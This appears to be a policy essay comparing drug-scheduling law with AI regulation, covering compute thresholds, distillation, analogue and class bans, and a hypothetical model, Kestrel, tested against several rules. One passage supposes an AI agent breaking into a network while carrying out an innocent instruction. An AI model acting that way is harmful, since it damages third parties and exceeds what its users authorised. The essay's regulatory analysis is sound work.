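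Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers will count compute in whichever way keeps a model below a threshold, though this is so far only a prediction. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations, but companies have good reason to save compute even without regulation, and nobody has produced evidence that a developer shrank a training run to escape a rule.

A cluster of models just under a threshold would be a warning sign of evasion. In France, where many employment duties start at 50 workers, economists have found far more firms with 49 workers than they would otherwise expect. The same test would be hard to apply to AI, since there are few frontier developers and they seldom publish how much compute they use.

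Developers also have only a modest incentive to evade classification at present, because a large developer that keeps one model below California's threshold avoids little more than a transparency report. If companies needed permission to release models above the threshold, they might go to much more trouble to stay below it.

Capable models can fall below a regulatory threshold without anyone intending it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training V3 took about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek also trained V3 on H800s, the chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fit the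 export limits. Both proxies for capability, training compute and chip performance, therefore missed the same model, although no one has shown that DeepSeek deliberately avoided either.

### Ability added after training

High-THCA flower passes the old hemp test as sold and becomes strong when the customer lights it. A model can similarly pass a compute test when its developer finishes training, then become much more capable when a user gives it software tools and time to reason. (No source draws this comparison, but the legal problem is the same: officials measure the product before its last step.)

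Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw two such weaknesses in the EU's AI Act. Article 51 counts the "cumulative compute" used for training, and it would be difficult to interpret those words to include reasoning at run time. The Act's systemic-risk rules apply to models, but systems and agents built from models may become the larger source of danger. Caputo added that regulators had probably relied on knowing the few companies that mattered, which would stop working if many more could reach the frontier.

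This was partly a forecast, since Caputo expected developers to turn away from pretraining as good data ran out. But the legal point does not depend on the forecast, because reasoning models already existed when Caputo wrote.

The new hemp definition suggests a remedy for evasion by counting what the product can become. For AI, evaluators would test a model with the best tools and largest budget a determined user could plausibly supply. They would have to guess what users will add, and a new tool could make last month's result too low. Laboratories know exactly how much THC a gram of THCA can produce, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for a model.

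### Drugs that resemble a listed drug

Congress tried to get ahead of chemists with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, usually called the Federal Analogue Act. It lets prosecutors treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if people are meant to consume it and it is close enough to a drug in Schedule I or II. The test has two parts:

1. its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of the listed drug;
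2. its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or greater, or the seller claims or intends that it is.

The statute's wording leaves some doubt about whether prosecutors must prove both parts of the test. Most courts say they must, but a Second Circuit opinion cites one appeals court that stated the test as if either part were enough and another that declined to decide. If effect alone were enough, a strong caffeine pill might qualify.

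Congress did not define "substantially similar". In *United States v. Forbes* (Babcock, 1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges against people accused of selling an unlisted stimulant, because the law's definition of an analogue, as applied to them, gave "neither fair warning nor effective safeguards against arbitrary enforcement". Defendants have mostly lost since then. The Ninth Circuit (2015) rejected a vagueness challenge partly because prosecutors had to prove that the seller knew he was dealing in analogues. The Second Circuit rejected another challenge in 2018 and followed that ruling in a later case, in which the seller of a stimulant argued that its three-dimensional structure did not resemble that of any listed drug.

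The leading case is *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden supplied powders known as "bath salts" to a video shop in Virginia and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the jury needed only to find that he knowingly sold a substance with similar effects and meant for people to take it. The Court held that this was not enough and that prosecutors must show either that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was, even if he didn't know its legal status. The Court added that this requirement eases concerns about vagueness.

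It protects people who sell something innocently, but it doesn't tell an honest chemist which substances count as similar. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a brief supporting McFadden, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) argued that appeals courts use markedly different tests of structural similarity because scientists have no agreed test. The argument continued in 2024, when Felman, Yanes and Breslow, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case of two men convicted over a synthetic cannabinoid. The government opposed the request in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024).

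### Distilled and modified models

Distillation produces something like a drug analogue. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs can gain much of that model's ability, without the compute used to train the stronger model counting toward its own total.

DeepSeek showed how little compute this can take. Alongside R1, it released smaller models made by training existing ones on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the total would be 4 billion, compared with the 18 trillion tokens that one of these models had already been trained on, so a single pass would add about 0.02% to its training compute. DeepSeek reported that the resulting 32-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

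DeepSeek owned R1 and was free to distil it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. If that is accurate, the companies evaded Anthropic's access rules, but distillation to escape a legal threshold is still only a prediction.

European guidance has a similar gap for modified models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This sensibly spares a firm that adapts a model to answer customers' questions, but it would generally also spare one that removed every safeguard, since that would use a tiny fraction of the threshold amount.

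New York dropped its provision on distilled models. A replacement could borrow the two-part test from the Analogue Act and require both descent from a covered model and similar dangerous capabilities. Descent alone would be far too broad a test, because it would cover a spam filter that a student trained on a few thousand chatbot answers. Descent could also be difficult to prove, since the outputs of popular models are all over the internet and a developer may train on them by accident.

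The EU already has something close to an analogue clause in the Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold. Its advantage over the American drug law is that the Commission tells a developer it is designating a model before the extra duties apply. McFadden's jury decided whether his powders were analogues after he had sold them, when he already faced prison.

### Labels that deny a use

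McFadden often sold his powders with labels that said "not for human consumption", and other sellers called their products plant food or research chemicals. The Analogue Act applies only to substances intended for human consumption, so sellers used these labels to try to avoid it.

The shop paid McFadden $15 a gram and charged its customers $30 to $70, far more than people pay for a bath product. In 2018 Congress told courts to consider this sort of evidence, including how the seller marketed the substance, whether it works for its stated purpose, and how its price compares with that of the product it is sold as. Congress also said that a lack of marketing for human consumption doesn't by itself prove that a substance wasn't meant to be consumed.

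AI companies can deny that a product is intended for a regulated use by adding a sentence to their terms of service. The European Commission's draft guidelines would limit such disclaimers, but nobody has tested those limits in an enforcement case. The American factors would apply fairly well to AI. A regulator could ask whether an assistant whose terms exclude recruitment has a button for importing CVs, or whether its price depends on the number of applicants it ranks.

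AI developers often know more about what their customers do than wholesalers of bath salts did. If a developer's terms forbid using its product to rank job applicants, and its logs show thousands of employers doing so, the disclaimer is hard to believe. But a rule that made developers responsible for everything in their logs would encourage them to read customers' private work or to stop keeping records.

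### Banning a whole family

A class-wide ban covers every substance that fits a general description. The DEA's temporary order of 2018, which Congress made permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025, covers any unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways. Prosecutors don't have to argue that a substance is substantially similar to a banned one, and a chemist can check whether a substance fits the description before making it.

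The ban seems to have reduced the number of new variants. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that law enforcement encounters with fentanyl-related substances fell by about 90%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. China introduced its own class ban during the later period, so the American order can't account for the whole decline. Deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising because traffickers went on selling fentanyl itself, which was already illegal outside medicine.

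The main objection is that similar structures don't guarantee similar effects. Naloxone is structurally related to morphine but reverses its effects. Scientists who opposed the permanent ban told Congress that early government tests had found at least one fentanyl-related substance that seemed to act like naloxone. The class has millions of possible members, so there could well be others. The Biden administration had proposed a faster way to release members that turned out to be harmless, but Congress left this out of the 2025 Act. It eased the research rules instead, which helps scientists find a useful member but doesn't help patients get it.

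A class-wide rule for AI might cover every descendant of a restricted model, including distilled and fine-tuned versions. Such a rule would be easy to understand, and developers could not evade it by changing a model's name or a few weights. But it would also restrict descendants that differ greatly from the original. If a company trained a restricted model further until it could only translate patents, the rule would still treat it like the original. Officials could consider an exception, but the model could change while they decided, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same.

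### Banning an effect

The United Kingdom went furthest. Its Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, makes it a crime to produce or supply almost any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Lawmakers had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, ordinary food and medicines. Possession outside prison is not usually an offence, but suppliers face up to seven years in jail. Labelling a substance "plant food" doesn't protect a supplier who is reckless about whether the customer will take it for its effects.

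The Home Office, the ministry responsible for drug law, found in its 2018 evaluation that the Act had largely ended open sales, as hundreds of shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. In official survey figures, use of new psychoactive substances among people aged 16 to 24 fell from 2.6% in the year before the Act to 1.2% in the year after. The survey had no comparison group, and use had already started to fall, so some of the drop would probably have happened without the Act.

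The evaluation also found that supply had moved to street dealers, and that use of synthetic cannabinoids remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The survey would have missed most of them because it covers households. A ban based on a drug's effects can therefore close the legal loophole completely while illegal sales continue.

The Act also produced new disputes about which substances it covered. Ministers accepted advice that "poppers", inhaled drugs that relax blood vessels, were outside the Act because they did not act directly on the brain. In 2017 two prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed on the argument that the gas was a medicine and therefore exempt. The Court of Appeal later rejected that argument for canisters sold for recreation. The government still put nitrous oxide on the ordinary list of controlled drugs in 2023, partly so that the police could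 act against possession.

An effect-based rule for AI would cover any model that could do a specified dangerous thing, such as breaking into a hardened network without help, regardless of its compute, parent model or stated purpose. Executive Order 14409 comes close to this for hacking. Such a rule is difficult to escape by redesign, since a developer would have to remove the dangerous ability or conceal it. But hacking ability is harder to define than the effect of a psychoactive drug, which was fairly settled when the UK wrote its rule. Whether a model can hack depends on the target, the budget and the tools, so developers would probably argue about those, as the defendants argued about nitrous oxide.

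### What each remedy costs

Lawmakers can also keep a clear line and add an anti-avoidance clause, which disregards steps people take mainly to get around the line. US banking law, for example, requires banks to report cash deposits of more than $10,000 and makes it a crime to split a larger sum into smaller deposits to prevent the report. Someone who happens to deposit $9,000 does not break this rule.

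| Rule | Can a company tell in advance whether it is covered? | What it covers unnecessarily | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of names | Yes | Very little | Anything new |
| Numerical line | Yes, if it can measure the number | Harmless products over the line | Products redesigned to fit |
| Similarity test | Often not until a court decides | Lookalikes with little danger | Different designs with the same effect |
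| Whole class | Usually | Harmless or useful members | Other families |
| Effect test | Only if the effect is easy to test | Ordinary products that nobody thought to exempt | Hidden effects and illegal sales |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Usually, if its motives are honest | Innocent steps that look suspicious | Products that fit the line for honest reasons |

For compute thresholds, an anti-avoidance clause could treat training runs that a developer had split, or affiliates it had created to divide its spending, as one. Of the remedies in the table, this one probably burdens honest companies the least. But it depends on the developer's motive, not on how dangerous the model is. The clause wouldn't apply to a developer that trained a very dangerous model with only 10^24 operations because it had found a better method.

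LawAI recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, review the rule often and let agencies revise it quickly. It acknowledges that agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality and that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. A purpose clause also leaves companies somewhat less certain about what the rule covers, because a court might apply it to a model that its wording seems to exclude. That uncertainty is tolerable when the rule only requires a company to publish a report, but it would be much harder to defend in a criminal law.

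A clear threshold combined with a power to designate models below it seems the best of these arrangements for general-purpose models. Most developers would know whether the rules applied to them, and the rest would get notice before any duties began. The weakness is that designation is slow, because officials have to notice the model, test it and defend their decision. If the developer has already published the weights, people will have copied the model before it is designated.

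## Classifying a general-purpose model: a worked case and the limits of the comparison

One model can meet some regulatory triggers and miss others, even when lawmakers wrote them to address much the same dangers. A hypothetical model, Kestrel, illustrates this.

Kestrel's developer trained it with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, has no larger model, and had $200 million in revenue last year. Kestrel is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but the company sells it in Europe and the United States as a coding assistant. Its manuals, advertising and terms of service all describe programming and consistently exclude high-risk uses. A private hospital in Spain buys a licence for its software team. Someone on the team connects Kestrel to the emergency department's intake forms, and the department starts using it to rank waiting patients by urgency.

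### Kestrel under six triggers

| Rule | What decides it | Result | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute presumption | Compute above 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Developer |
| EU high-risk uses | Emergency triage is in Annex III | High-risk | Hospital, as provider |
| California's SB 53 | Compute below 10^26 | Not covered | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified benchmark | Unknown | Nobody; the framework is voluntary |
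| Entity trigger at $1 billion of research spending | The developer's budget | Probably not covered | Nobody |
| CSA-style test | Danger and accepted use | Roughly Schedule II | Developer and all registered users |

Kestrel's training compute is 3.6 times the EU threshold, so its developer must notify the European Commission. The developer could try to rebut the presumption by pointing to rival models that are better at most tasks, but Kestrel's hacking skill would make that argument hard to win.

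The triage result depends on what the hospital does. One high-risk example in the European Commission's draft guidelines is a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. Kestrel's developer has clearly ruled out such uses, so the hospital has changed the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties, which it probably didn't expect when it bought a coding assistant. The duties start in December 2027, and a private hospital that introduced the tool before then would not have to meet them until it significantly changed the tool's design.

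The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user, rather than the provider, defines the intended purpose of multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. The hospital is responsible for Kestrel under either reading, but the two readings would lead to different results if the developer had advertised Kestrel for everything.

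The hospital could not avoid the high-risk class by having a nurse approve each ranking. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, although it can help to show that a task is merely preparatory. Nor could the hospital avoid the class by splitting the tool into one module that summarised symptoms and another that ranked patients. The Commission would treat them as a single system because together they influence the decision. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, warns that one module intended for an Annex III use makes the entire system high-risk. But the triage rule would not apply if the hospital used Kestrel only to schedule appointments, or to estimate healing times to manage its beds.

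If Kestrel also assessed patients clinically, it might be a medical device. It would then probably be high-risk as a regulated product, and the AI Act's duties would start eight months later, in August 2028, though medical device law already applies. Some of these details may change, because the Commission will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

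None of the American rules clearly applies. California's threshold is almost three times Kestrel's training compute. Executive Order 14409 concerns hacking ability, so it could cover Kestrel, but the developer would have to ask the government to find out.

By a rough estimate, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample entity trigger would not cover the company either. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training Kestrel took 9 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 25 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $50 million. The company would have to spend another $950 million on research in the same year to reach the $1 billion threshold.

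No source applies the CSA's findings to an AI model, so the last row of the table is an inference. Kestrel has a high potential for abuse if officials judge it by its hacking skill. It has an accepted use, since programmers rely on it every day. Dependence has no obvious equivalent for an AI model, so I leave it out of the test. These two findings point to Schedule II, which would limit Kestrel to registered users.

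A new model, however, has no history of abuse. Officials might compare Kestrel with the models that beat AISI's hardest cyber range and choose a lower schedule for it.

The triage would hardly matter under a CSA-style test. It resembles off-label prescribing, which drug law allows. The EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, cover the triage and would do so even if Kestrel couldn't hack.

### Changing one fact at a time

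| Change | Result that flips |
|---|---|
| Revenue rises to $600 million | None |
| Training compute rises to 1.2 × 10^26 | California covers the developer, but without the strictest duties |
| Training compute falls to 6 × 10^24 | The EU presumption no longer applies |
| The developer advertises Kestrel for almost any office task | The EU provider's duties move from the hospital to the developer |
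| The developer publishes the weights | None |

Tripling the company's revenue makes no difference, because California considers revenue only once a developer has crossed the compute threshold. If the company crosses that threshold without a rise in revenue, it takes on only the lighter duties, such as transparency reports.

The lower compute figure is roughly what a rival would need a year later to match Kestrel, if training keeps getting about six times as efficient each year. The rival's model would be just as good at hacking, but the Commission would have to notice it and designate it individually.

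Changing the stated purpose changes who is responsible, although the model stays the same. Under the European Commission's draft, the broader advertising would make Kestrel high-risk even if no hospital bought it. The Spanish hospital would then have only a deployer's duties.

Publishing the weights probably adds more danger than any other change in the table, because anyone could remove Kestrel's safeguards and nobody could withdraw the model. Yet publication changes none of the results. The EU presumption still applies, since the Act's concessions to open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. The other rules depend on how the developer trained the model, what the company earns or spends, what the model can do and what people use it for.

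Under the CSA-style test, Kestrel would stay in Schedule II, but that schedule's controls depend on a chain of registered suppliers, which would no longer exist. Schedule I would not fit either, because Kestrel has an accepted use. Lawmakers could close this gap by making publication a separate trigger, so that a developer planning to publish a capable model's weights would first have to test the model with its safeguards removed.

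### Combining capability and use

Kestrel's hacking skill and its role in triage endanger different people. A patient could die because Kestrel wrongly put them at the back of the queue, and a model that knew nothing about hacking could make the same mistake. An intruder could use Kestrel to attack the network of someone with no connection to the hospital. A single trigger is unlikely to deal with both problems.

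Maldonado proposes keeping two layers of law separate. Laws on frontier models would deal with catastrophic risks, while other laws, such as Colorado's statute on automated decisions, would deal with discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, which depend on how people use a system. The two layers could refer to each other.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on drug approval to support a similar division. It concludes that FDA-style testing works best for applications with a definite purpose. For the underlying models, identifying every possible harm in advance may not be feasible, and the rules that protect the financial system from collapse may be a better guide. The institute still wants developers to document their models and training data, since evaluators of applications need that information.

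A combined design would base the developer's duties on the model's capability and the deployer's duties on how the model is used. Kestrel's developer would have to test the model's hacking ability, protect its weights, and report serious incidents, regardless of who its customers were. The hospital would have to test the triage tool on past cases, check whether it ranked some groups of patients wrongly, and train staff to overrule it. Those duties would be the same whichever model the tool ran on.

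Access tiers could connect the two sets of duties by giving each user only the capabilities they need. Ranking patients doesn't require the ability to write a cyberattack, so the emergency department could use a version that refuses such requests. The hospital's security team might get the full version, with written permission to test only the hospital's own network.

Executive Order 14409 contains parts of such a system. According to the Federal Register, officials must help operators of critical infrastructure, such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. An American hospital that used a restricted model to find a flaw in its scanner's software could report it to the clearinghouse.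 But approval to use a model for security would not show that the model can safely rank patients.

A combined design is most likely to fail where responsibility passes from one company to another. Suppose an update makes Kestrel better at programming but slightly worse at judging chest pain. The developer has no reason to test triage, and the hospital may not know that the model has changed. The law would have to require developers to announce significant updates and keep the old version running while hospitals repeat their tests.

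The law would also have to require some documentation from developers of models below the capability threshold. Otherwise a hospital could choose a weaker model and get no information about it. The EU avoids much of this problem by requiring documentation for general-purpose models well below its systemic-risk threshold.

### Classes between a ban and free sale

The CSA is of little use as a model for access tiers outside medicine, because it generally bans nonmedical use of the drugs it controls. Lawrence and Pozen propose two new schedules that would fall between a ban and an ordinary market.

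| | Schedule A: harm reduction | Schedule B: managed market access |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Very dangerous drugs for which bans make matters worse | Less dangerous drugs that companies would oversell |
| Main example | Heroin | Marijuana |
| Suppliers | Registered programmes, preferably public or non-profit | Registered businesses |
| Controls | Dosing, supervision, storage and security | Advertising, free samples, potency and lobbying |

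Under Schedule A, people could take heroin at a supervised facility. Lawrence and Pozen cite more than 90 such programmes worldwide, and reviews concluding that they reduce deaths and infections. The CSA is currently an obstacle, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that it forbade a planned site in Philadelphia, despite the organisers' good intentions. Excluding businesses would remove the profit motive for creating new demand.

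Schedule B would legalise a drug federally, but companies would have to accept limits on marketing to register. They would have a reason to avoid causing too much harm, because officials could respond by moving their product to Schedule A. States could keep stricter rules under either schedule.

A drug could also be in both a medical schedule and a new one. For example, a patient could get fentanyl through a doctor under Schedule II, while someone dependent on it could get it from a programme under Schedule A.

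Gillespie and Oliva doubt that new schedules alone would change much. They ask who would manufacture opioids for Schedule A and what incentive manufacturers would have. The few American sites that operate openly do not supply drugs and often have no licensed medical staff. Gillespie and Oliva worry that federal registration would bring the surveillance and restrictions that already limit access to methadone clinics.

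Gillespie and Oliva also criticise a precedent that Lawrence and Pozen use. The precedent suggests that an agency can leave a new class empty for years if it dislikes the class. In 2008 Congress told the DEA to create a special registration for prescribing controlled drugs remotely, and it repeated the instruction in 2018. The DEA proposed a rule in January 2025, but the registration still did not exist when Gillespie and Oliva wrote in 2026.

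Their broader objection is that American drug law tends to add exceptions while leaving power with the same institutions. This is a good reason to doubt that the new schedules would be enough by themselves. The objection applies less to Lawrence and Pozen's full proposal, which would also take scheduling away from the DEA. But Gillespie and Oliva see little improvement in giving the decision to the Attorney General, who would face many of the same political pressures.

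No source applies these schedules to AI, but Schedule A suggests a way to help researchers who have no employer or client to vouch for them. A public or non-profit laboratory could let them use a restricted model on its premises and have staff check their results before they are taken off site. Without that option, some researchers might turn to a published model that nobody monitors.

The laboratory could not train a frontier model itself, so it would face the supply problem that Gillespie and Oliva identify. The law would have to require developers to provide a model, and it would have to specify who paid. It could also let applicants start under default conditions if the agency missed its deadline for writing rules.

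Schedule B would suit products whose makers profit from heavy use that harms the user, which might include some companion chatbots. It would help less with Kestrel, because limits on advertising would not deter an intruder.

### Where drugs and models differ

These borrowings only make sense if models resemble drugs in the relevant respects, and in several they don't.

The most obvious difference is that a model is easy to copy. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit a second can transfer it in under two hours. Someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they like, whereas a pharmacy robbery yields a limited number of tablets. Production quotas and stock checks therefore offer few lessons for AI. The CSA's requirement that companies register and secure their premises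 before they handle a drug is more useful, because a developer may never be able to reverse the first leak.

Updates to a model weaken the case for a lasting classification. But drug law sometimes treats a new formulation as a new product, as it did with the capsule and liquid forms of THC. A similar rule for AI could require new tests after any significant update.

Updates can also make a hosted model easier to control than a drug. When Purdue introduced tablets that were harder to crush, people still had the old ones in their medicine cabinets. An AI developer can replace a faulty model on its servers for every user at once.

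Unlike heroin, which does nothing until someone takes it, an AI agent could break into a network while carrying out an innocent instruction. Prescriptions and registration are less useful against this danger because they are meant to stop people with bad purposes. Criminal law is limited in the same way. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally, but they would struggle to prove a crime if nobody intended the break-in. The CSA's practice of assessing a substance before asking who holds it is still relevant, because an agent's abilities matter whatever its user intends.

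A model also combines many more abilities than a drug does, so a single finding of accepted use is almost meaningless and a single schedule is too crude. Lawrence and Pozen's idea of placing one drug in two schedules is more promising, as long as the developer can keep the versions of a model apart. If a simple prompt unlocks the hacking skill in the emergency department's version, the two versions are effectively the same.

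Drugs mainly affect the people who take them, although alcohol is a partial exception. The AI Now Institute distinguishes between the users of an AI system and the people it is used on, who often have less power and may not know about the system. In the triage case, the hospital is the user and the patients bear the risk. Arguments for letting adults choose their own risks therefore carry less weight for AI than for drugs.

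A gatekeeper with a duty to the person at risk is still valuable despite this difference. Doctors have such a duty to their patients whatever software they use, but a landlord who screens tenants with AI has no comparable duty to applicants. Medicine also has other gatekeepers. Gillespie and Oliva point out that pharmacists and insurers often block a prescription after a doctor has written it. Similarly, an insurer could refuse to cover a hospital until the hospital had tested its triage tool.

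Perhaps the most important difference is prohibition. Lawrence and Pozen argue that drug bans tend to backfire because demand is inelastic, meaning that sales fall by a smaller proportion than prices rise. If enforcement raises a drug's price by 50% and sales fall by 10%, the illegal trade takes in 35% more money (1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35). Enforcement also encourages dealers to sell stronger drugs, which are easier to smuggle. Police in the United States arrested more than 1.5 million people a year for drug offences in the late 2010s.

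AI rules need not have these effects. Capability rules mostly apply to a few companies, and governments can enforce them with fines. A programmer who loses access to one model can usually switch to a slightly weaker one without suffering withdrawal. The failures of drug prohibition are therefore weak evidence that restrictions on AI models would fail.

Some demand for AI may still be inelastic. A bank that expects attackers to have a strong model will pay a lot for an equally strong one, and so will the attackers. Just as drug enforcement favours compact drugs, rules aimed at large training runs could also give developers a reason besides cost to get the same abilities from smaller runs, which are harder to detect.

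If lawmakers threatened AI users with prison, they could repeat a harm caused by criminal penalties in drug law. Gillespie and Oliva describe how investigations and prosecutions have made doctors reluctant to prescribe for pain and addiction, even when treatment is appropriate. A hospital's security team might likewise stop using a restricted model if one mistaken request could lead to a criminal case.

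Lawrence and Pozen also describe a ban that worked. Methaqualone, a sedative sold as Quaalude, became a club drug in the 1970s, and the DEA shut down the market soon afterwards. The ban succeeded partly because people could still get safer sedatives such as Valium. The closest equivalent for AI would be to restrict a dangerous capability early while leaving ordinary users a good model without it. Restricting the capability would be much harder once someone had published the weights of a model that had it.
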